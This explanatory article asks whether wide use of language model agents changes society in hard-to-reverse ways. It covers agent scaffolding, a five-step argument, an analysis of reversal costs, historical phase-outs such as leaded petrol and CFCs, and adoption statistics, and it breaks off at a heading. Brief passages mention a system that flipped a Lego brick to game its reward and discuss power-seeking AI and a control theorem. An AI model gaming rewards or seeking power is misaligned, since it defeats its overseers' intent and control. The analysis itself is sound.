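# Will the Wide Use of Language Model Agents Change the World in Ways That Are Hard to Reverse?

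## The claim and the argument behind it

A language model agent is an AI system in which a language model decides what to do next and acts through software tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a payment service. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. ChatGPT and Claude are well-known products that run on language models. Since 2023, developers have been connecting these models to tools, first in experiments that took a few days to build and later in commercial products. Some writers now argue that the wide use of these agents will change society in ways that are hard to reverse. Their argument has several parts, and each can be true or false independently of the others.

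### One task, step by step

Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's evening flight from Lisbon to Munich. She types, "Get me there by noon tomorrow, spend at most €300 more, and keep my hotel booking if you can." A language model alone can only reply with text. It keeps no memory between exchanges and cannot start anything by itself. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Lazar and Cuéllar, 2025) describes three kinds of software, called scaffolding, that make up for these limits. Perceptual scaffolding gathers what the model needs to know from the traveller's message, the airline's notice and her calendar. Cognitive scaffolding adds memory, planning and checks, such as a stored note that she refuses overnight layovers. Action scaffolding uses the model's text to carry out actions.

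The scaffolding puts all of this into one long text, adds a list of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns a line in a fixed format that requests a flight search. The scaffolding recognises the format, runs the search, adds the results to the end of the text and sends it all to the model again. The direct flight costs €410 more, which is over the limit, so the model's next output requests connecting flights. One through Zurich costs €260 and arrives in time. In further rounds, the model outputs a message to the hotel about a late arrival and a request to pay. Depending on how the developer set it up, the scaffolding may stop at that point and ask the traveller to approve. After the payment, the agent saves the new itinerary to its memory and tells her that the trip is booked.

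The system is an agent because the model chose each step based on the result of the last one. If a programmer had fixed the order of the steps and used the model only to word the message to the hotel, the system would have been an ordinary program, even with the same model and tools.

A chatbot given the same request lists some flights and leaves the booking to her. Chatbots and agents differ by degree. In *Frontier AI Ethics*, Lazar (2024) counted the ChatGPT of that time, which could browse the web and run code, as a rudimentary agent. He distinguished such systems, which take turns in a conversation, from more capable agents that carry out longer sequences of actions without direct supervision.

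Agents also differ in how much of a job they take over. Lazar and Cuéllar separate task-autonomy, the ability to finish a particular task without human instruction or oversight along the way, from role-autonomy, the ability to fill a whole human position, which includes deciding what tasks need doing. The rebooking agent has task-autonomy. A corporate travel manager also has role-autonomy, since she notices that a strike is likely, moves a meeting before anyone asks, and decides that the company should send fewer people next year. Lazar and Cuéllar regard the distinction as a continuum, and they base their analysis on agents with a good deal of task-autonomy and little role-autonomy. Such agents could still remove jobs, because some positions consist of little more than tasks that somebody else assigns.

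### Where the claim came from

The idea that people will want agents is older than language model agents. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could remain a "tool" that works out the best action and displays it, as Google Maps displays a route, but leaves a person to act on it. The essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this restraint would not survive competition. Part of his case rests on Amdahl's law. If one step takes up a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. A person whose approvals take up half the total time in a trading system therefore limits it to twice its present speed, however good the software becomes, and a rival who removes the person escapes the limit. Gwern added that customers want to reach their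 destination and care about directions only as a means. He granted that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together might slow or even stop adoption, but he thought the pressure to adopt agents would remain.

In the spring of 2023, two hobbyist programs, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, provided concrete examples for this argument. Each put GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in a loop that split a goal into subtasks, worked on them, called other software, and used the model again to judge progress. Seth Herd (2023), in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, noted that a first version had taken about three days to build and inferred that improvements might come easily too. He expected that within a year the internet would be full of such bots and anyone could launch one, for good or ill, though he said he was unsure of these predictions. Some who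 had tried the programs were less impressed. One commenter on Herd's post found that both strayed from the task on jobs as simple as writing blog posts from a list, and concluded that ordinary chats had owed much of their success to a person's constant corrections.

Herd revisited his forecast after OpenAI released o1, a model specially trained in step-by-step reasoning. Progress had been a bit slower than he expected. Step-by-step reasoning had not helped models much until they were specially trained for it, agents had struggled to read web pages until they could process them as images, and developers had been more enthusiastic about improving models than agents. Herd was not sure that agents had changed AI safety work yet, but he still thought they were likely to be the first transformative and dangerous form of general AI.

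Others on the same forums argued that people would build agents whatever anyone advised. Larks (2024), in *LLMs as a Planning Overhang*, observed that the leading models were getting better at planning and forecasting while pursuing no goals of their own, and worried that the first goal-directed agents could draw on all that skill at once. Larks considered restricting agents while promoting tools, but doubted that this would work because researchers love making things. The post then raised the opposite option of speeding up agents so that they arrive while the models they can consult are still weak. *AGI isn't just a technology* also treats agents as close to inevitable and cites Gwern for the reason. Both posts concern what people will build, which doesn't establish that agents will be widely used or that wide use would be hard to reverse.

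Some early writers welcomed agents. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that language model agents are easier to align, meaning easier to keep to what people intend. Their main example was a simulated village in which each character was an agent with a written backstory, a running record of its observations, and a daily plan that the language model drew up from the two. People can read such an agent's goals and plans because they are written in plain English. In an example of the older method, training by numerical reward, researchers rewarded a system for the height of the bottom face of a red Lego brick, hoping it would learn to stack the brick on a blue one, but it learned to flip the red brick over. A person can simply tell a language agent to put one brick on the other.

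Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini applied this reasoning to an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith had multiplied four conditional probabilities and arrived at about a 10% chance of catastrophe from loss of control if someone develops artificial general intelligence.

| Proposition, given those above it | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than comparable unsafe ones | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
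| Some systems meet inputs that set off power-seeking | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| The power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses power | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make clear that they assumed the size of each reduction for illustration, so the table shows how much the result depends on that assumption but does not measure the actual risk. They also conceded that it may be safer to avoid building agents at all. The contrast they relied on has since become less clear, as Lazar and Cuéllar report that developers now make extensive use of reward-based training in language model agents too. Their prediction that language agents would spread is more relevant to the question of lasting change. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected this because such agents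 can do more than rival designs, take instructions in ordinary language, and give reasons that governments, companies and consumers can follow.

Lazar's 2024 essay dealt with daily life rather than catastrophe. He tried to describe the most likely and consequential social effects of agents over the next five to ten years, and picked three roles for them: companions, "attention guardians" that filter online content by what a person says they want to see, and "universal intermediaries" that stand between a person and all their software. The rebooking agent is a small example of the last. Lazar thought that universal intermediaries could give extraordinary power to whoever shapes their behaviour, or free people from the big platforms if everyone could run their own. He thought the agents of the time were not reliable enough to work unsupervised where the stakes were high, and he left open whether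 the overall effect would be good or bad. His closing sentence mentions in parentheses that people might decide to "abandon them entirely", but those who expect changes that are hard to reverse doubt that people will keep that choice.

### The argument in five steps

None of these writers states the whole argument. Put together from their parts, with the missing links added, it runs like this.

1. Agents are coming into common use quickly. Common use means that people and organisations regularly hand real tasks to agents; a product on sale that few customers run does not count. The step is false if trials seldom turn into routine work, or if agents settle in one or two trades, such as programming, and stay there. Lazar and Cuéllar describe one way this could happen. Agents that can do a task, but cannot do it dependably, might stay out of consequential work for years, much as self-driving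 cars took years to get from demonstration to dependable service.

2. People and firms arrange their work around agents, so giving them up costs more each year. A travel company that has let its booking staff go must hire and train new people before it can switch its agent off. Since the step describes a trend, a cost that is high but constant would not satisfy it. It also fails if agents mostly slot into existing jobs, where people keep enough practice to take the work back, or if replacing an agent becomes cheaper over time.

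3. Control over embedded agents weakens. Here the right to stop a system matters less than the practical ability to stop it in time and at a bearable cost. Agents need not misbehave for this to happen. Gwern expected that the more people trust an AI system, the less they will check its answers, and a manager may have full authority to halt a system that her company cannot do without for a day. What would refute the step is monitoring, limits on permissions and means of shutdown that improve at least as fast as the amount and importance of the work that people delegate. If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right that people can read an agent's plans and disable it when the plans look dangerous, that counts against this step.

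4. The resulting changes are large and lasting. They might instead be small, or large and brief, or the kind of thing that would have happened without agents. Lazar and Cuéllar give a warning on the last point: many people predicted that AI-generated content would bring down democracies, and so far it has mattered little beside the other pressures on them. They also show how a temporary shock can have long consequences. When much of American manufacturing moved to China, unemployment took over a decade to recover, and the losses fed political disaffection in the places that suffered them.

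5. So society must adapt, and cannot count on undoing the change. This is an inference from the other steps, and it can fail even where they hold. A legislature might act early, before the cost of giving agents up has grown, or a public that finds the results intolerable might agree to pay that cost. The wording also matters. "Cannot count on" allows that reversal may succeed, and says only that it would be unwise to plan on it.

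None of the first four steps implies the next. Millions of travellers could use agents to book their trips and go back to booking by hand within a week. A few hospitals could come to depend on agents that hardly anyone else uses. A large employer could keep perfect control of the agents that replaced its staff and still permanently change a town. Someone who gives each step a probability of 80%, and treats the steps as statistically independent, should give all four together a probability of only 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The steps are probably correlated, since quick adoption makes dependence more likely, which would make the joint probability higher, though never above 80%. The conclusion might be true even if one of the premises is false. If giving agents up is very expensive and their effects are large, society may be unable to undo those effects even with every agent under firm control.

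The five steps don't settle whether agents are a good thing. An optimist who shares Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view can accept them all, taking the third to mean that it becomes harder to switch off systems that mostly work well, just as the spread of electricity is hard to reverse but few people want to reverse it. A pessimist can accept them too. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, is an online supplement to a book which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. It explains the move to agents much as Gwern did, as one that makes business sense and that users want. The optimist and the pessimist would disagree about whether to welcome the result, and whether to use the time before dependence sets in to speed agents up or hold them back.

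## What "hard to reverse" means

"Hard to reverse" has a definite meaning only if we specify what would be undone, who would undo it, how quickly they could do it, and how much money and effort it would take. Without those details, the use of agents could count as easy to reverse, because anyone can cancel a subscription to an agent, or as impossible to reverse, because nobody can put the world back exactly as it was.

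### Four levels of reversal

Suppose a travel company has replaced most of its booking staff with agents. If a new model misreads visa rules, the company can return to the previous version. If the supplier raises its prices, the company can switch to another supplier. It can also stop using agents for booking and hire people again. The most complete reversal is to undo the effects the agents have already had on customers, former staff and the travel industry. The times given below for each reversal are rough guesses for a medium-sized company.

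| What the reversal undoes | Who can do it | How quickly | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of one model | The company or its supplier | Hours or days | New tests, some lost output |
| Reliance on one supplier | The company | Weeks or months | New contracts, connections and training |
| Use of agents for the task | The company, or a legislature for all companies | Months or years | Hiring, training, higher running costs |
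| Effects of past use | Often no single party | Years, or never | Repair and compensation, where these are possible |

A change can be easy to undo at one level and impossible at another. If a travel company's agent emails a customer's medical records to the wrong hotel, the company can quickly switch the agent off, but no one can make the recipient forget what the records contain. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and keep, the developer can't withdraw it, but the travel company can still delete its own copy. Sometimes people can repair the effects of a use without ending it, as when the company refunds a wrong booking and keeps using the agent.

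Writers who call the effects of AI irreversible often have the last level in mind. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) warns of "potentially irreversible" impacts when AI becomes part of physical and economic infrastructure. The harms it lists include the depletion of resources and the erosion of local and Indigenous knowledge. A farm that shut down its AI system would use less electricity, but it would not get back what its older workers knew about the soil if they had retired without teaching anyone.

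The answers also depend on who acts. If one travel company stops using language model agents, it may lose customers to rivals that still use them. If a legislature makes every travel company stop at once, most of that risk disappears, though customers may pay more everywhere. Anyone who says that society can't go back should therefore say whether they mean a firm, an industry or a country.

### When those in charge will go back

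A simple test predicts whether those in charge will undo a use. They will do it when

harm avoided > switching cost + benefit forgone.

The switching cost is the money, time, retraining and lost output involved in replacing the system. It occurs once, whereas the harm and the benefit continue every year, so the result of comparing them depends on how many years ahead people look.

Say the travel company's agents save it €2 million a year, and their mistakes cost travellers €4 million a year in missed connections and wasted hotel nights. Rebuilding a human booking department would cost €3 million. Over five years, going back would save travellers €20 million and cost the company €13 million, including €10 million in lost savings. Together, the company and travellers would be €7 million better off.

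The company may keep the agents anyway. If it refunds only a tenth of what travellers lose, it compares €2 million in refunds with the €13 million cost of going back. It would go back only if it had to bear more than 65% of the harm. A law that made it liable for all the losses would reverse its decision without any change in the technology. The test usually fails from society's point of view because the people who would pay for a reversal are not the people who suffer without one.

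A short horizon has a similar effect. Over a single year the harm is €4 million and the cost of going back is €5 million, so a manager judged on this year's results would keep the agents even if the company were fully liable. Ignorance matters too, because people count harm that nobody has measured as zero when they make the comparison.

Delay can make going back cost more than the harm it would prevent. Suppose that ten years later few trained booking clerks are left, and rebuilding the department would cost €12 million. Going back would then cost a total of €22 million over five years, which is more than the €20 million of harm. Even a fully liable company with a long horizon would be right to keep the agents. Any mistake would have been in letting the switching cost rise earlier.

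### Strict and practical irreversibility

A change is strictly irreversible if nobody can undo it. The extinction of a species is the standard example, and the publication of a secret is another. A change is practically irreversible if it could be undone in principle, but doing so would take more money, effort or time than the people able to do it are willing to spend. The travel company's position after ten years is practically irreversible.

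Practical irreversibility depends on people as well as technology, so a cheaper substitute, a scandal or a new law can end it. Strict irreversibility is permanent, although people can often limit the damage. For example, a company can't make a leaked password secret again, but it can change the password.

Path dependence and lock-in describe how practical irreversibility comes about. Path dependence means that earlier choices influence which later choices are available or easy. Lock-in is the strong form, in which leaving the existing arrangement is very difficult or impossible. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled how small early leads can grow into lock-in. Nearly every technology is path dependent, so path dependence in the use of agents would not by itself show lock-in.

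*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses railways as an illustration, and they are a good one. Early British lines had tracks of different widths, and Parliament settled the dispute in 1846 with the Gauge Act. In the United States, more than twenty incompatible gauges existed before the Civil War, and the Union's victory sped up the adoption of one of them. Jedlička doesn't mention how differently the losing gauges disappeared. Britain's Great Western Railway ran some broad-gauge trains until 1892. In the American South, railway companies moved about 11,500 miles of track to within half an inch of the standard width over two days in 1886, after months of preparation. A railway that changed its gauge alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours, but the southern companies changed together.

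Jedlička's larger complaint is that accounts of a slow slide into dependence on AI include the feedback that speeds the slide up but leave out the feedback that slows it, such as strikes, protests and political movements, which could redirect the spread of AI or reverse it. He is right that a forecast should include resistance, but his historical cases are weaker support for reversal. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. The mills kept their looms, and Jedlička himself grants that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived.

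### A theorem about irreversible decisions

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose building AI safety around this notion. They define an irreversible decision as one with a "large expected cost of reversal", whether that cost is physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. This is practical irreversibility, and it answers only one of the four questions. Shu and Wei don't specify how large the cost must be or who must bear it. Their examples also differ in how reversible they are. They include the use of armed force, where deaths are permanent, and binding legal judgments, which a higher court can sometimes overturn. Another example is shutting down critical infrastructure, such as a power station, which engineers may restart within hours, though a patient on a ventilator may have died by then.

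Their reason for concentrating on such decisions is that rare errors add up. If each action has a probability *p* of contributing to an irreversible loss, and agents take *N* independent actions, the probability of at least one loss is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With a one-in-a-million risk per action and a million actions, the chance of at least one loss is about 63%. The formula is sound, but two of its assumptions are debatable. First, copies of the same model share the same faults, so their errors are not independent. They would tend to occur together, which makes a loss in any given period less likely but larger. Second, the total risk rises with the number of actions only if developers fail to make each action safer at a similar pace. Shu and Wei assume that the risk per action never falls below some minimum above zero.

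Since nobody can prove that an AI system will always be right, one proposal is to limit what it has authority to do. Its measure of control is the product of four quantities: the rate at which a person, institution or AI system makes decisions, the average impact of those decisions, the number of places where they take effect, and the share of them that nobody outside can reverse in substance. Under this definition, whoever has the most control governs the whole system.

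Their main theorem has three conditions:

1. AI systems have no authority to carry out irreversible decisions.
2. AI systems have no direct control over critical resources, such as weapons, computing clusters or capital accounts.
3. The power of AI systems to expand their own abilities and permissions grows no faster than a limit that outsiders set and review.

Shu and Wei conclude that if all three always hold, every AI system has less control than the most powerful human institution, and people continue to govern.

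For irreversible decisions, this conclusion only repeats the first condition. If AI systems have no authority over such decisions, people hold whatever authority there is. For control in general, it doesn't follow from the conditions. Suppose a ministry makes 10 decisions a day, each with an impact of 100 and an effect in 10 places, and nobody can overrule it. Its control is 10 × 100 × 10 × 1 = 10,000. An AI system approves a million small refunds a day, each with an impact of 1 in one place, and outsiders have no real chance of reversing half of them. Its control is 500,000, or fifty times the ministry's. No refund is costly enough to count as an irreversible decision, and the system controls no critical resource, so all three conditions can hold while the conclusion is false. In the proof, Shu and Wei narrow the claim to the areas that matter for sovereignty, where the conditions have already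 removed the AI system's authority.

The third condition has a separate problem, because it limits how fast permissions grow but not how far. Permissions that grow each week by 1% of their starting level will double in a hundred weeks.

The theorem also requires the conditions to hold at all times, and Shu and Wei give reasons to expect that they won't. They describe organisations that let AI systems make recommendations, then carry out low-risk actions, then handle exceptions, with each step saving money and none looking like a transfer of power. Their equation for path dependence also makes going back harder by assumption. In each period, an AI system's fit with its surroundings grows in proportion to the share of tasks it handles. The equation has no term for decline, so it implies that a company that stopped using agents would forever keep every arrangement it had built around them.

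The argument still supports a sensible rule for granting permissions, which is that no single unreviewed system should take actions that are very hard to undo. Engineers who design safety-critical systems already follow this rule in some form. However, it applies only to single decisions. When the travel company let its clerks go one at a time, it could have replaced any one of them within a month. Replacing the whole department was expensive, but nobody ever made a single decision to let the whole department go. Shu and Wei acknowledge that their claims still need testing in particular industries.

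### Four technologies that people tried to give up

There is some evidence of how hard reversal is in practice from these historical cases, in which governments tried to end a use that had become normal.

| Technology | Use began | Use ended | What outlasted the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 2021 | Lead in soil and dust, lasting harm to health |
| CFCs | About 1930 | 1996 in rich countries, 2010 elsewhere, with exemptions | Damage to the ozone layer, into the 2060s or later |
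| Asbestos | Late 1800s | 1999 in Britain, 2005 across the EU, not yet worldwide | Fibres in buildings, disease decades after exposure |
| Nuclear power in Germany | 1960s | April 2023 | Radioactive waste |

Lead was added to petrol to improve engine performance. *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* (Kannampilly, 2021) reports that doctors warned early on that it was toxic, nearly a century before the last country stopped using it. By the 1970s almost all petrol contained lead. Rich countries acted first, and the United States completed its ban in 1996. But 117 countries were still using leaded petrol in 2002, according to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), a statement by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which led the campaign against it. *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline* (Fuels & Lubes) records that most of Africa stopped by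 2006 and the Asia-Pacific region by 2007. Algeria, the last country to use leaded petrol, announced its decision to stop in June 2021 and ran out of stock a month later.

UNEP estimates that the ban on leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths and saves $2.45 trillion a year. UNEP campaigned for the ban, so its estimate calls for some caution, but even a small fraction of that sum would pay for many refinery upgrades. Yet the campaign alone took 19 years. Refiners had to invest in new equipment, and oil dealers and lead producers resisted. Much of the harm fell on children, who had no say. Few cases fail the reversal test more clearly. The ban also couldn't undo the harm already done. Studies suggest that exposure lowered children's IQs by 5 to 10 points, and those who are now adults will not regain them.

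CFCs are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) names man-made substances as its primary cause. In 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to restrict ozone-depleting substances, and every country has since ratified it. Countries have now taken 99% of these substances out of circulation, according to World Meteorological Organization figures in Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026).

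Ending the use took about two decades from the treaty, but undoing the effects will take much longer. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Such dates tend to slip. In 2006, scientists expected the damaging chemicals to fall to their pre-1980 level by 2049. By 2022 they expected this in 2066, so the remaining wait had grown from 43 years to 44, as the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* reports. Revised models and leaks from old equipment each explain part of the change. The treaty also exempts substances that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals. Its negotiators assumed that about 0.5% of this material would escape. *Continuing Industrial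 Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at about 3.6% and estimates that these leaks could delay recovery at middle latitudes by seven years.

Even a successful reversal can be hard to see while it is happening. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 ozone hole was one of the weakest since 1992. A year later, unusual weather produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring, according to NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere. Judging the treaty by a single season would have led to opposite conclusions in the two years. NOAA still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century, and one of the scientists involved estimated that the 2026 hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

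The use of asbestos has been only partly reversed. British factory inspectors documented lung disease among asbestos workers in 1930, but Britain didn't ban the last type until 1999. The US Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses in 1989, but a court struck down most of the ban two years later. Russia, Kazakhstan and China still mine asbestos. Even where it is banned, its fibres remain in older buildings. The cancer they cause takes decades to appear, and was still killing more than 2,000 people a year in Britain twenty years after the ban.

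Germany gave up nuclear power for different reasons. A 2002 law provided for a gradual exit, but in late 2010 a new government extended the reactors' lives by 12 years on average. In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. By that summer the same German government had closed eight of the country's 17 reactors and promised to close the rest by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis. The cost of closing the reactors had hardly changed between the two decisions, but voters and ministers now thought that keeping them would do more harm. They may have been wrong, since coal plants replaced part of the lost power and polluted the air. People in charge can reverse a choice even when society would be better off keeping it. The exit has itself become hard to reverse, because the operators have been dismantling the reactors.

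### What made reversal possible, and whether agents are similar

Four conditions helped in the successful cases. First, there were few producers. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and four utilities ran Germany's reactors. Second, good substitutes existed, or industry soon developed them. Third, the harm became visible, as in satellite images of the ozone hole. Fourth, governments could enforce the rule. Under the Montreal Protocol, members restrict trade in the banned substances with non-members, and monitoring stations can detect violations by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Asbestos had fewer of these advantages. By the 1980s its dangers were well known and substitutes were available for most uses, but many countries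 mined it, large numbers of builders used it, and a court struck down the American rule.

This survey draws its lessons from abandoned technologies, so it favors successful reversals. The four conditions may have been just as common among failed attempts, which attract less attention. Asbestos and the leaded fuel that small piston aircraft still burn reduce this bias a little. Adding every technology that stayed in use would not remove it, because nobody has seriously tried to give up most of them. Electric light, for example, has lasted because people like it. A fair sample would consist of widespread uses that a government or a large movement tried to end, whether or not the attempt succeeded. These four cases can show that reversal is possible and what it involved, but not how often it succeeds.

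The first condition partly holds for agents. Jedlička notes that a few large companies control leading AI research, and a government could order a company in its jurisdiction to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers. But Meta and DeepSeek have released open-weight models not far behind the leading ones, and hobbyists can write the scaffolding themselves, as Auto-GPT showed. A government could therefore restrict the most capable agents far more easily than agents in general.

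Substitutes for agents already exist, since people and ordinary software did the same work before. Chemists had to develop replacements for CFCs, whereas a travel company only has to go back to how it used to book flights. But unlike a replacement refrigerant, this kind of substitute can deteriorate when it isn't used, because clerks retire and their successors may never learn the work.

Some harms are easier to see than others. A wrong payment shows up on a bank statement, but a slow loss of skill across a profession has no such record, and it may be as hard to attribute to agents as early lead poisoning was to petrol. Restrictions are also easier to enforce on some users than on others. Banks and hospitals hold licences and keep records, so a regulator could forbid them to use agents for certain decisions and check whether they obey. It would be much harder to stop people from running open-weight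 agents at home, because there is no equivalent of air monitoring to detect them.

The best precedents are also less encouraging because in each case people gave up one way of providing a service but kept the service. Drivers kept their cars when lead was removed from petrol, households kept their refrigerators after the end of CFCs, and Germans kept their electricity. The closest equivalent for agents would be to replace a dangerous model or design with a safer one that does the same work. A country that wanted its travel companies, banks and hospitals to stop delegating decisions to agents of any kind would be asking them to give up the service too, unless people could still do the work about as cheaply and as well.

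## How far and how fast agents have spread

How much a country would lose by ending this delegation depends on how much of it goes on now. Published figures for the use of agents range from under 1% to nearly 100%, mainly because they measure different things. If the travel company's office software includes an agent that nobody has opened, the agent is available but the company hasn't adopted it. Adoption begins when a clerk uses it for a real task. Frequency is a separate measure, since the clerk may then use the agent every hour or twice a year. Depth of delegation is also separate, since the clerk may ask only for a list of flights or may let the agent book and pay without asking anyone.

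The first step of the argument is that agents are quickly coming into common use. Evidence for this has to cover how widely, how often and how deeply people use them.

### Availability

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agents that were on the market at the end of 2025. The researchers started from 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that people without programming skills could set up. Each product also had to make at least three tool calls without help. A tool call is a model's request to use a tool, such as the flight search in the rebooking example. In 2024 and 2025, developers released 24 of the 30 or gave them major agent features.

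Thirteen of the products are platforms that companies use to build agents for their own work, twelve are chat products with tools, and five are browser agents. Many run with little supervision. Some browser agents give the user no easy way to step in before they finish, and several company platforms run agents without human involvement whenever an email arrives or a database changes. Developers document a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but four agents that act on their own have no documented stop control. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the index's 240 entries on safety, which cover matters such as test results.

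The index can't show how many people use these products. A product could meet its test of impact because the developer was worth at least $1 billion, even if hardly anyone had tried the agent. The index also leaves out agents that companies build for internal use and those that only write code or analyse contracts, some of which may have many users. Counts of tools can't show how many people use agents either. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 tools for agents, but its review of earlier research reports little evidence on how common agents with action tools are.

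### Adoption

The best representative survey of American firms, the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, asks about AI of every kind. Every two weeks, the Bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses from a pool of 1.2 million (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). It asks whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at 17% to 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Kent Applied, a consultancy, reproduces the full Census series in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In that series, the share was 17.3% in mid-November 2025, 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October.

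Longer comparisons are unreliable because the survey question has changed. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes to that question in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to its broader replacement by February 2026. Much of that increase must come from the wording. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The next two readings were 24.2% and 25.0%.

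Estimates of AI use also depend on whom a survey counts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a November 2025 survey in which about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on answers from nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. These figures could all be accurate, but they include AI use that doesn't involve agents. A firm can truthfully answer yes if one employee asked a chatbot to reword an email.

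McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, surveyed 1,993 companies in June and July 2025 and found that 62% were at least experimenting with agents. A company counts as experimenting even if only one team tries an agent for a week, and a single survey can't show growth. Staufer and colleagues, who cite the survey, also warn that such reports are prone to hype and conflicts of interest.

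Suppliers can count use directly, but only among their own customers. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), all OpenAI employees or paid contractors, studied Codex, an OpenAI programming agent that people increasingly use for other office work. Among people who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, as of June 2026, 17.3% of those with business accounts and fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts had used Codex at least once. These figures leave out some use of agents, because ChatGPT can also browse the web and run code. In one week of June, it used a tool in about 22% of its turns. Codex had more than five times as many weekly users on 1 June as on 1 January, with the fastest growth among people who weren't developers.

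*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied a more general product, the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, between July and October 2025. It counted only requests in which the agent took control of the browser or acted on another application, such as an email account, and not web searches alone. Personal use made up 55% of these requests, and the largest categories were productivity and learning. Use was much higher in rich countries, and people in digital technology made up 28% of those who tried the agent.

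Yang and colleagues report how groups compare with each other, so their figures don't show what share of all Comet users tried the agent. They also excluded business customers. The average user from the first group to get access made nine times as many agent requests as the average user who joined at the general release, but this ratio needs correcting because the first group had 105 days to make requests and the last group had 20. At the same daily rate, the first group would still have made about five times as many. Early users were probably keener, but by less than the ninefold ratio suggests.

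### Frequency

Johnston and colleagues also measured how much text each product generated, counted in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The results look very different from user counts.

| Group | Used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of tokens generated by Codex and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Business accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
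| OpenAI's own staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

A small number of people account for most of the difference. On personal accounts, the average Codex user generated at least 20 times as many tokens with it as the average user generated with ChatGPT. Codex's share of tokens can therefore look small or large depending on whether it is averaged across people or calculated from their combined tokens. Suppose nine lawyers each generate 100 tokens in ChatGPT and a tenth generates 1,000 in Codex. Codex's share for the average lawyer is 10%, but its share of all the lawyers' tokens is 53%. Among real legal staff with business accounts, the average share was 1.9% and the combined share was 17.6%. Among engineers, they were 26.8% and 88.3%. Token shares also overstate how much work people have moved to agents, because an agent generates a lot of text to reach a result that a chatbot might have given in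 a paragraph.

Surveys suggest that most people still use AI lightly. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that 12.1% of working-age Americans used generative AI at work every day in August 2024, and 12.6% a year later. The Census series has risen steadily since the article appeared, so its conclusion that business adoption had stalled no longer holds for the number of firms. But the daily figures show how adoption can grow while intensive use barely changes.

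At OpenAI, where staff have no usage limits, the median employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on a day in June 2026. The heaviest 1% of users there ran at least about 71 hours of agent time a day, which requires several agents running at once. Outside OpenAI, about two-thirds of Codex users never ran more than one agent at a time during the week that Johnston and colleagues examined.

### Depth of delegation

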